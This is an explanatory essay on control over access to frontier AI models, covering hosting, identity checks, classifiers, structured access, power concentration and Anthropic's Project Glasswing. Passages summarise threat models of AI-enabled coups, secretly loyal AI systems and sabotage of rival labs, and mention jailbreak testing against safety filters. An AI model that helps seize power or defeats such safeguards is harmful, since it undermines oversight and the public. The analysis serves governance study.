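# Who should control access to advanced AI: access rights as a source of power

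## What it means to have access to an AI model

Access to an AI model is the ability to send it a question or a task and get a result back. A handful of companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the most capable models at any given time, known as frontier models. They mostly keep these models on computers they control and let customers use them over the internet. They therefore decide who may use a model, how much and for what, and they can change those decisions later. Since 2026, governments have begun to take part in these decisions.

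An access right is a recognised entitlement to use an AI model on stated terms, which someone grants and may be able to withdraw. The allocator is whoever decides which people or organisations get access, and on what terms. As firms, hospitals and armies come to rely more on frontier models, an allocator's decisions will matter more to people who had no part in those decisions. How much power the allocator has depends on what it controls, which is partly a technical question.

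### Weights, compute and hosting

A language model such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT consists mainly of a very large file of numbers, called its weights. During training, the developer runs a program that adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model performs well on enormous amounts of text and other data. When training ends, the file contains nearly everything the model has learned, and anyone who has the file can copy it like any other.

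The model file does nothing until someone runs it, and running it takes compute, the computing capacity needed to train or run AI models. According to *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026), a model produces text in tokens, pieces of typically three to four characters, and each token requires a pass through the whole network, on the order of a trillion arithmetic operations. Training is a single, intensive period of computing, but a model needs more computing for as long as people use it. Somebody has to pay for chips and electricity every time a user asks a question, which is one reason providers ration access even among customers they are happy to serve.

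A developer can give someone a model's weights. The recipient can then run the model on their own machines, change it by further training (fine-tuning) and pass on copies, and the developer cannot monitor or prevent any of this. Models whose weights anyone can download are called open-weight models. A hosted model instead stays on the provider's computers. Users type into a chat page or connect their own software through an API (application programming interface), and they receive only the model's output. Because every request passes through the provider's machines, the provider can refuse any of them.

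### How a provider controls a hosted model

Anthropic publishes a good deal about how it controls access to Claude, which makes Claude a convenient example.

Companies control access first through user accounts. An ordinary user must be an adult in a supported country and must give correct details. Some users must also prove their identity. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company may ask an individual for a physical government photo ID and a live selfie, and an organisation for its legal name, address and registration number as well. An outside firm, Persona, collects and holds the images. TechRadar reported the start of these checks in April 2026 in *Claude wants your passport as identity verification*. OpenAI also occasionally requires a government ID, and its help page *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says it is "unable to provide any exceptions".

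Knowing who the users are, a provider can sort them into access tiers, classes of users who get the same capabilities on the same conditions. Some of the sorting goes by price: Claude has a free plan and several paid ones. Some goes by trust. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two products that are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and is open to all users. Organisations that want Mythos have to apply and show a beneficial purpose in one of those fields. (Anthropic had earlier restricted models of this class to a small number of vetted partners, through a programme called Project Glasswing.)

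Within a tier, usage limits determine how much a customer can use the model. Anthropic sells its Pro plan for $20 a month in the United States, with one limit per five-hour session and another per week. The plan has no fixed number of messages, because long conversations and more demanding models use up the allowance faster. Anthropic may also change the limits at its discretion and does not guarantee uninterrupted service.

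Classifiers also limit access. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes them as smaller AI systems that detect when a user asks for help with a restricted task or when the model starts to produce something harmful. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that, for Fable 5 and 5.1, classifiers check every request together with everything else the model reads, such as files and search results. They look for offensive hacking techniques, much of the biology that could serve both medicine and weapons, attempts to copy the model by harvesting its answers, and a narrow set of tasks in building other frontier models. When a classifier flags something, the system normally reruns the request on a weaker model from Anthropic's Opus line, notifies the user and labels the answer. If the user has turned this switching off, a blocked request pauses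 the conversation instead. The restrictions on copying the model and building rivals to it plausibly protect Anthropic's business as well as the public, and an outsider can't easily tell how much they serve each purpose.

Filters like these also catch harmless requests. Understanding AI, in *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* (2026), reported that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade shortly after Fable 5 launched, though it soon stopped doing so. Anthropic does not recommend Fable 5 or 5.1 for professional biology research. To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, it also charges for requests that the biology filter stops before any answer appears. So two people can pay for the same named model and get different capabilities, depending on their work. Even professional testers could not readily tell whether Fable 5 or a lesser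 model had answered them, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

Providers also keep records. According to the same article, Anthropic required all Fable 5 users to let it retain their prompts and the model's outputs for 30 days, and some testers withheld their confidential test questions for that reason. Logs let a provider find patterns of misuse that no single request would reveal, and see in detail what its customers are working on.

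The last and bluntest control is revocation, where a provider closes a user's account or withdraws a model from everyone at once. A user banned by Anthropic can submit an appeal form, which goes to Anthropic's own Safeguards team.

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) assessed twenty controls that apply while a model is in use and found that fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial production. The ratings are largely one researcher's judgement, though a second rater checked seven of them and agreed exactly on five. The controls hold against users of low to medium skill, and only if the company running the model cooperates. Ansari rated none of them adequate against a highly capable state that runs a model itself.

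### Structured access

The idea behind these arrangements is called structured access, and it can be traced fairly clearly to *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022), written when OpenAI was admitting approved users to GPT-3 through an API. Researchers at the time were mostly asking which models and code they should publish and which they should keep secret. Shevlane thought this question was too narrow, because a model's weights are both information that people can inspect and copy and a tool that does work. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information, much as a keycard opens certain rooms without making its holder the owner.

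He distinguished two sets of controls that a developer needs. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what purpose. Modification and reproduction controls prevent the user from altering or rebuilding the system to escape the use controls. Both are far easier to enforce when the developer hosts the system, since the user has no copy to tamper with.

He argued that withholding part of the information is a poor substitute, giving the example of DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot whose output was often offensive. Its makers published the model but left out the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could do nothing with the model without that code, but anyone who found a replacement online had full use of it. No amount of partial disclosure allowed only the good uses. A developer also cannot take back information after releasing it, or stop recipients from passing it on.

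Structured access, once a description of one company's practice, is becoming a proposed norm. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would confine the most capable systems to hosted interfaces or structured access agreements, with identity checks, logging and revocation, so that some party is accountable for every use.

Letting AI developers control access to their models gives them a great deal of power, an objection Shevlane raised himself. He replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access and leave developers to apply them, as shops apply the legal drinking age. He also argued that giving everyone the weights would spread less power than people suppose. Each user could do as they like with their own copy but would have no say over what others do with theirs. Wide use of a technology and collective control over it are therefore different kinds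 of "democratisation", and open release can undermine collective control. These replies seem right as far as they go, but the first works only if an outside body actually sets the rules, and until one does, developers decide who gets access.

Later work broke the decision into parts. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, separate what a developer shares (the weights, the code, the training data or only the outputs), how it shares them (such as letting people query, inspect or fine-tune the model) and with whom (staff, governments, auditors, researchers, the public). Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, call the full set of these choices for one model its access regime. In their example, a company gives the weights to a government safety institute, lets trusted researchers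 fine-tune the model and gives everyone else a chat page. They found that companies made such choices ad hoc and with little transparency. OpenAI's safety framework, for example, mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties without defining what made a party trusted. Kembery and Reed wanted companies to publish their conditions for granting or revoking access in advance.

### Access as a bundle of rights

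The taxonomy describes what a user receives, but not who can change it. An analysis of fisheries, *Property-Rights Regimes and Natural Resources* (Schlager and Ostrom, 1992), helps identify who can. It argued that property in a shared resource is a bundle of five rights, which different people can hold. Here is how those rights apply to an ordinary Claude Pro subscription, according to Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025).

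| Right | In a fishery | What the subscriber holds | What Anthropic keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Entering the fishing ground | Signing in from a supported country | Suspending or ending access |
| Withdrawal | Taking the catch | Getting answers, plus any rights Anthropic has in them | Setting the usage limits |
| Management | Deciding how, when and where people fish | A few settings, such as opting out of most training on their data | Changing the features, the filters and the terms |
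| Exclusion | Deciding who may enter | Nothing; even sharing the account breaks the terms | Deciding which people and countries to serve |
| Alienation | Selling or leasing management or exclusion | Nothing | Transferring the contract to another company without restriction |

Schlager and Ostrom call someone who holds only the rights of access and withdrawal an "authorized user". A "claimant" also has the right of management, a "proprietor" has those three rights plus exclusion, and an "owner" has all five.

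The Claude subscriber is an authorized user, and a weak one even by the standards of fishing. Alaska's salmon fishers are authorized users too, since the state designed their permits and a commission decides how many to issue, but they can freely sell those permits. A subscriber needs Anthropic's written consent to transfer the contract. A right also implies that someone else has a duty to respect it, and the duties on Anthropic's side are light. The company may modify, suspend or discontinue the service "at any time without notice to you", though it says it will strive to give reasonable notice before it stops offering a service. If it ends a subscription bought on its website for a reason other than a breach or a legal requirement, it refunds the unused portion. Where the law allows, it caps its liability at six months' payments or $100, whichever is greater, which for someone paying $20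 a month comes to $120. (Business customers have separate terms, and a large one may be able to negotiate something firmer.)

None of this is unusual for a $20 online service, and a company that built a model has a better claim to manage it than anyone has to manage wild fish. But Schlager and Ostrom locate the real power in management and exclusion rights, because the people who hold them write the rules under which everyone else uses a resource. Access and withdrawal rights only let people use it under the existing rules.

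Those upper rights need not all sit with one party. In Turkey, the government leases coastal lagoons to fishers' cooperatives, which manage the fishing and keep outsiders away but cannot sell either right. With AI models the state already holds a part of exclusion: Anthropic's terms forbid use in countries under a US embargo and let the company cut off a user where the law requires it. The possible allocators, alone or in combination, are these:

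- Developers: the company that built the model picks its users and writes the terms.
- Markets: access goes to whoever will pay the price.
- Governments: the state orders, permits or forbids access.
- Public bodies: a publicly funded institution shares out access according to need or merit.
- Nobody: the developer publishes the weights, and anyone with enough compute can run the model.

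## Why control over access could become power, and why it might not

Every allocator on that list except the last can turn a user away. How much this matters depends on what the user can do next. Someone who loses a chatbot subscription and signs up with a competitor the same afternoon has lost very little, whereas a hospital that has rebuilt its work around one model may have nowhere else to go. So the claim that control over access could become a central source of power needs several things to be true together:

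1. Advanced AI can do work that now requires the cooperation of many people.
2. Whoever can withhold it can weaken rivals and reward allies.
3. Only a few organisations can supply it.
4. The substitutes are worse.

If all of these conditions hold, the suppliers have power over everyone who needs the work done, and so does any government that can give the suppliers orders. If there are many suppliers, or the substitutes are nearly as good, a supplier's refusal is only an inconvenience.

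### Economic, political and coercive power

Economic power is the most familiar kind. The only good supplier of a product can charge far more than it costs to provide, and economists call the excess a rent. An AI provider could also give one law firm or drug company a better model than its competitors get, in return for money, data or goodwill. The favoured firm would then win customers largely because of its access rather than its own efforts. The provider would need a lead only in the capability that matters in that trade, and only while the firms are competing, rather than a monopoly over AI in general.

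Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and experts, any of whom may refuse, stall, leak or strike. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) argues that AI could end this dependence. Once AI systems can do the work of soldiers and civil servants, a leader could have systems that follow only his instructions. Strikes would also lose their force, because the leader could replace the strikers.

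If a government replaces ten thousand officials with an AI model hosted by a company, it no longer depends on officials who might refuse its orders, but it does depend on a company that might refuse it access. People who trust the company more than the government could see this control as a last check on the state, while people who trust the government more could see it as a private veto over public decisions.

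Coercive power is the threat to cut someone off. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described how it works in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), an article about finance and the internet. Global networks tend to run through a few hubs, and a state with legal authority over a hub can exploit it in two ways. It can watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect") or deny an adversary the use of the hub (the "chokepoint effect"). One of their examples is SWIFT, the Belgian service banks use to send each other payment instructions. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks on European orders and under American pressure, and Iran then had much more trouble getting paid for its oil.

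A hosted model has both features of a hub, because the provider can log requests and revoke accounts. The provider may seldom need to revoke an account, since a customer that depends on one model will concede a good deal to avoid losing it. When a threat to revoke access succeeds, outsiders can see little evidence of it.

The comparison with SWIFT is limited because an AI user can switch models on its own. A bank needs SWIFT because nearly all the other banks use it, so leaving by itself would be of little use, but a new AI model works just as well if nobody else switches to it. A model is therefore a chokepoint only to the extent that the alternatives are worse or switching is expensive. Each cut-off also gives every other customer a reason to line up a second supplier.

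### Exclusive access

Forethought gives the most detailed account of how unequal access could lead to a seizure of power. Its term "exclusive access" means that only a small group can use a capability. Forethought also worries about AI systems that are openly or secretly loyal to one person. Those become most dangerous after an army or government has put AI to work on a large scale, whereas exclusive access could be dangerous before then.

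The argument is that a small group's ability to take over a country depends on how much its access to AI exceeds everyone else's. If everyone had AI with superhuman skill in strategy, hacking and weapons design, the group would still struggle to take over, because others could use the same tools to stop it.

Forethought expects this difference to grow between AI projects. When it wrote in April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led GPQA Diamond, a hard test of scientific knowledge. It thought the field could narrow further as training costs rise, and that governments might merge projects for security. The first project to automate AI research might also extend its lead, then protect it by buying chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or even sabotaging them. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. If AI research speeds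 up, the same delay will mean a much larger difference in capability between internal and public models.

Forethought expects access to narrow inside the projects too. Many employees can now use the newest models with few safeguards, and companies have good reason to restrict this as the models become more dangerous. But a chief executive could demand unrestricted and unmonitored use, and a head of state could do the same on grounds of national security. Once AI systems do the research, human researchers no longer need access. The few people who still have access could hide what the models can do, since no rule when Forethought was writing required a company to disclose the capabilities of a model it used only internally.

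A group that controlled access to advanced AI could use it to design weapons without employing anyone who might blow the whistle, or to hack autonomous weapons that the state already uses. It might not need many weapons, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening. A head of state could instead use superior advice from AI to win elections, find gaps in the constitution and dismantle the checks on his power one at a time.

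All of this depends on AI surpassing the best human experts in these fields, which Forethought said was far beyond the systems of 2025. Its prediction that access would be restricted did not depend on AI that capable. By 2026 Anthropic was limiting its strongest cybersecurity model to approved organisations, on safety grounds much like those Forethought had expected. Whether this arrangement, Project Glasswing, was itself a case of exclusive access is disputed. Restricting a dangerous tool gives some people exclusive access to it, even when the aim is to keep it from criminals.

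Forethought's answer is to share each kind of capability as widely as its dangers allow, and never to leave it with one actor.

| Capability | Who should have it |
|---|---|
| Strategy and general intellectual work | The public where possible; otherwise employees, board members, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments |
| Hacking and cyber defence | At first, those who secure critical systems, with several parties monitoring them; later, more users |
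| AI research | Employees and auditors, so that nobody can build in secret loyalties that others cannot detect |
| Military | Few users, with several government bodies overseeing development and use |

For strategy in particular, trusted outsiders should get the same access as the head of state and the project's executives. If a developer won't share a capability with them, it should at least show them the records of how others use it. Sharing a model may still achieve little if a few people control most of the compute, since insiders who can run far more copies for far longer will get far more out of it.

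The remedy depends on the outsiders being independent. An auditor who uses a model on the developer's terms is only what the fisheries analysis calls an authorised user, and the developer can end the arrangement when the auditor becomes inconvenient. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of its safeguards, but replies that one side cannot rewrite a contract alone, that other powerful people would resist losing their share, and that many would-be usurpers are opportunists who act only if they get the chance. That is a fair defence of imperfect measures, but it works best if the sharing begins early, while the other parties still have something to bargain with.

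### The case that leads do not last

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, dispute the premise that only a few organisations can supply advanced AI. They argue against legal scholars such as Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, who think AI may be a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. Railways fitted this description because laying track was expensive and carrying one more passenger cost little. AI looks similar because training a model is expensive and answering one more question costs little.

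Goldstein and Salib reply that a fixed cost keeps competitors out only if it is large relative to the market. They put the cost of training GPT-5 at perhaps $1 billion and the yearly cost of running OpenAI's models at around $5 billion, against revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025. Investors will fund a newcomer on those terms. In 2017, Google had the money, the computers and the key invention, but OpenAI and Anthropic still overtook it.

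Their main argument is that matching the leader some months later is cheap, for two reasons. Better methods halve the cost of training a model of given quality about every eight months. Performance also rises slowly with compute, so doubling performance takes several orders of magnitude more compute. A company that settles for a slightly worse model therefore saves most of the expense. Their example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that trained its V3 model for just over $5 million in late 2024. V3 far outperformed GPT-4, which had cost OpenAI more than $100 million.

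It is worth putting numbers on this. If costs halve every eight months, then after six months an exact match still costs about 59% of what the leader paid. Suppose also that doubling performance takes a thousand times the compute. A model 90% as good then needs about 35% of the compute, and with six months of better methods it costs about a fifth of the original. So catching up in six months is cheap for a follower that accepts a somewhat worse model, and not especially cheap for one that insists on equality. (DeepSeek's saving was much steeper, but V3 came some 21 months after GPT-4.)

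Goldstein and Salib also reject the idea that user data locks in a lead because a popular model collects more data, improves and so becomes more popular. Companies now improve their models largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. Good problems and realistic practice environments are scarce, but engineers can build them without a large user base. Training too much on users' reactions can even do harm, as OpenAI discovered when a version of GPT-4o became excessively flattering. Goldstein and Salib accept that data from use could matter again, for instance if models learn trades such as electrical work by directing people on the job.

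They add that several models can survive because customers have different tastes, and that prices have fallen steeply. Even if the leading companies earn unusually high profits for a few months, those profits may be useful as a reward for research before competition drives them down. For now, they recommend leaving the market alone.

Goldstein and Salib make a strong case about models, but they set aside chips and cloud computing, which every follower needs. They find those markets more concentrated and take no firm view of their future. Followers may also depend on the leaders themselves. Anthropic already blocks attempts to copy Claude by collecting its answers. If such copying has helped others keep up, tighter control over access would leave them further behind.

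A company can lack market power, in the economist's sense of being able to overcharge, and still have other kinds of power, such as deciding whom to serve. Goldstein and Salib imagine four AI companies in 2045, each taking in $10 trillion a year and keeping about 1% as profit, roughly what an American grocery store earns. They still call these companies "immensely powerful."

### How large the lead was in late 2026

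By the end of 2026 one model had a wide lead on the Remote Labor Index, a test built by the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs. The test gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, with the client's brief and files. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI did at least as well. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent scored 2.5% when the index was released, and by mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%.

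In a table Anthropic published in November 2026 on its product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, the new model scores 41.3%, followed by Anthropic's Opus 5.5 with 21.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 20.8%. A design agency with Fable 5.2 could hand over about two projects in five. An agency that Anthropic had banned from all its models could hand over only about one in five, which is a substantial handicap in a competitive trade.

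The gap is wider still on RoboDojo Sim, a simulated robotics test that Anthropic ran itself, where Fable 5.2 scores 64.9% and GPT-6 Astra 29.8%. Most other gaps in the table are much smaller. On FrontierSWE, a coding test, Fable 5.2 scores 69.9% and GPT-6 Astra 65.5%. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads Fable 5.2 by 53.9% to 51.4%. The table also leaves out GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI also released in November and which Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, ranked second on its general index. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a separate test of long professional tasks, the top four models come from four different companies and score within about three points of each other.

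Leads have also been short. Fable 5 led the general index by four points when it launched in June, but Artificial Analysis found that the lead had shrunk to one point within about five weeks. In September, Artificial Analysis scored GPT-6 Astra level with Fable 5.1 on coding. On the Remote Labor Index, Astra scored 20.8%, well above the 15.8% that had made Fable 5 the leader that summer. If the two sets of results are comparable, a competitor passed Fable 5 in about three months, and two months later Anthropic had doubled the best score again.

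A user whom all the leading companies refuse can still download an open-weight model, which nobody can take back. The research organisation Epoch AI follows these models in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and the UK's AI Security Institute tested their hacking skills in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Their estimates of the lag behind the best closed models are these:

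| Published | Who measured it | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 in 2025 |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Visual and spatial reasoning | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking | 6–7 months |

The tests differ too much to show a clear trend, but a lag of three to seven months fits Goldstein and Salib's account well. However, each figure gives the age of the closed model that the best open model has just matched, not how long open models will take to match today's leader. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) places the open model GLM-5.2 level with a version of GPT from 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 is nine points higher on the same scale. AISI likewise warned that its results do not predict whether open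 models will repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

Being a few months behind can also matter much more for some kinds of work than for others. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks from which Anthropic earns its money. In tax work, as tested by *DAYJOB* from Surge AI, a company that sells training data, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passes 10.8% of attempts, GPT-6 Astra 4.8%, GLM 5.3 0.4% and Kimi K3 none. No model is good at this work yet, but a tax adviser with access only to open models would have essentially no usable AI help.

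### What a six-month lead is worth

Take two companies, A and B, that would split $1 billion of profit evenly if they used equally good models. A gets a better model six months before B does, and while that lasts A's expected share rises from 50% to 70%. (The numbers are invented.)

Suppose the whole billion depends on one ten-year contract, which the customer awards in month five. A's lead raises its chance of winning by 20 percentage points, so the lead is worth $200 million. B catches up in month six, too late to compete for the contract.

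Now suppose the same billion arrives as $100 million a year for ten years, in a market where customers constantly reconsider their choice. Only $50 million is at stake during the six-month lead. A gets an extra 20% of that, or $10 million, which is a twentieth of what the lead was worth in the single contract.

This second result depends on how customers behave and whether A can renew its lead. If half of the customers A gains never go back, A keeps an extra 10% of the remaining $950 million, and the lead is worth $105 million in all. If A releases a new model every time B catches up, and so always stays six months ahead, the advantage lasts the full ten years and is worth $200 million, as much as a brief lead at the decisive moment.

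Goldstein and Salib write about continuing markets, where their argument is persuasive as long as customers can switch providers easily and the market leader changes over time. Forethought writes about contests that are decided once, and a coup is the extreme case because the winner can prevent another contest.

Even in a contest decided once, the leading model isn't always necessary. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM 5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. An attacker whose downloadable model is good enough doesn't need a better one. A lead is more useful to defenders. AISI describes the lag of open models as preparation time, when people with the best closed models can repair systems before others get the same abilities without safeguards.

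### What is observed and what is forecast

Providers have been observed to have the ability to withhold a hosted model. The claim that doing so weakens rivals is an inference, supported by gaps in test scores and the effect of sanctions in finance, and it will hold more strongly in some trades than in others. The premise that substitutes are worse also varies by trade. In late 2026 it was true of freelance design and tax work but barely true of much coding.

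The number of suppliers is small but has been growing. Artificial Analysis counted six laboratories with a model above 50 on its index in July 2026, up from two in early June. Forethought expected the field to shrink, which has not happened so far, but it tied that expectation partly to an acceleration in AI research that may still come.

The premise that AI can replace the cooperation of many people is mostly a forecast. Every army and civil service still relies on people who could refuse an order. AI scores on freelance projects rose sharply, from 2.5% to 41.3% in a year, but Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that these projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean AI could take over a whole profession.

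Many specialists still take the forecast seriously. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025, who placed the centralisation of power among the five most severe risks from AI. The experts put the chance that it would cause a catastrophe by 2030 at more than 10%, even with practical countermeasures. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or something like a global collapse of democracy. These figures are averaged opinions, and they cover every way that AI might concentrate power, not only control over access.

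Much depends on what happens once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. If progress speeds up for everyone, followers may stay a few months behind, but more progress will happen each month, so a six-month lead could be like a lead of several years today. If progress speeds up mainly for whoever gets there first, the followers may never catch up.

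## Project Glasswing, where a company chose who could use its model

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic had a lead of this kind in one field, computer security, and had to decide whom to share it with. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model. It said the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic offered the model only to trusted partners it had chosen (organisations approved to use a model before, or instead of, everyone else) and called the programme Project Glasswing.

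Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives examples of software flaws that the model found almost entirely without human guidance. OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. In the video software FFmpeg, automated tests had run the flawed line of code five million times without catching the problem. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to gain complete control of a machine from an ordinary user's account. Whoever finds such a flaw first can use the same model to help repair it or exploit it.

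Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called the programme a departure from the way companies had released frontier models until then. OpenAI had set a smaller precedent in February 2019, when it published only a small version of GPT-2, its text generator, because it feared that people would use the full version to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August, shared the withheld ones with a few research groups, and published the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two recent graduates of Brown University had built and published a copy. But no business depended on GPT-2, and by the end of the staged release anyone could download the weights. Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, though it hoped to release later models of the same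 strength once it had safeguards it trusted.

### Who got in

Anthropic named eleven outside partners. Three sell cloud computing (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), four make hardware (Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA) and two are security firms (CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks). The others are the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, which anyone may inspect and reuse. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 unnamed organisations that build or maintain critical software. It said it chose the partners because their systems make up a very large part of what attackers could target. Maintainers of open-source software could apply through a separate programme, but the announcement included no way for other companies to apply.

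Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In return, the partners were to use the model for defence and share what they learned with each other "to the extent they're able", which is a weak obligation. Anthropic promised to report publicly on the results within 90 days.

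On 2 June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries, in fields such as power, water and healthcare. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) set a sharper criterion than the one in April, requiring that a successful attack on a partner's code be potentially catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most partners could affect more than 100 million people. New members also had to meet its security requirements. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need the most advanced tools, so it had admitted at most about one in a thousand of them, or roughly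 200.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all partners in the project, sell Claude through their cloud services, and Amazon and Google had also invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. These ties aren't good evidence of favouritism, because any list of the companies whose software the world depends on would include most of the partners. The choice of CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks over other security firms is harder to explain. An excluded competitor could not tell from the published criteria whether it had failed to meet them or Anthropic had never considered it.

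### What defenders gained

In its May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. One partner bank used the model to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

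Outsiders could not check the total because most of the partners' findings were still secret, to give users time to install repairs. VulnCheck, a security company, found it odd that Anthropic's launch material claimed thousands of serious flaws but publicly identified only one. By November, Anthropic's findings had received 733 public identifiers, some of them for the same flaw. Epoch AI has studied a spike in the flaws disclosed by 21 major organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Mozilla. It thinks some of the increase almost certainly occurred because flaws became easier to find, though there may be other causes.

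The best public figures are for open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. Coopersmith (2026) passed on the May count to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated that count.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
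| Known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The patched share doubled, but the backlog tripled. The November count includes 3,225 reports that went to maintainers without an outside check, some of which may be false alarms, and Anthropic misses some patches that nobody announces. Finding flaws had become easy, and the maintainers who had to repair them, many of them volunteers, could not keep up. Several asked Anthropic to slow down. In August, Anthropic set up a fund of $35 million in usage credits to help open-source developers with repairs, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

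Organisations outside the programme also had some ways to protect themselves. Anthropic sold businesses a scanning tool called Claude Security, and in its first three weeks customers used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws. They were repairing their own code, which is much quicker than persuading volunteers to repair theirs. Outside organisations also benefited from other people's access, because a repair to Linux protects everyone who installs it. But anyone slow to install it may be worse off, since a published repair shows attackers where the flaw was.

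### One model, two products

On 9 June Anthropic released the same underlying model as two products. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with all its filters on, and Claude Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners with the cybersecurity filters lifted. Anthropic charged the same for both. A million tokens cost $10 as input and $50 as output, 60% less than with Mythos Preview.

Anthropic said that the filters interrupted fewer than 5% of sessions and that in the other sessions Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. It also planned to give a few biologists access to a version that kept the hacking filters but removed the biology and chemistry filters. Anthropic could therefore create a new access tier by switching off one set of filters for one group of users, without training another model.

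Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that in less than three months Anthropic went from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a model publicly. As late as 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later, on 9 June, it announced that it had such safeguards.

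There was evidence for the change of mind. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the filters on any request, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute, however, made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic had also accepted filters so broad that they stopped many harmless requests, which is an easier standard to meet than filters that are both strong and precise. The release may well have been reasonable. But Anthropic set the standard, judged that it had met it and earned the revenue from the release, and no outside body had to agree. (Later in June the US government intervened and ordered it to suspend access to both models.)

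### How applicants get in

OpenAI had begun its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, as a pilot in February 2026, offering $10 million in credits. A week after the Glasswing announcement, it expanded the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (OpenAI, 2026) said it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI wanted to use objective criteria and automated checks instead. An individual could qualify with a photo of a government ID. Willison (2026) noted that the photo went to Persona, the firm that also checks Claude users.

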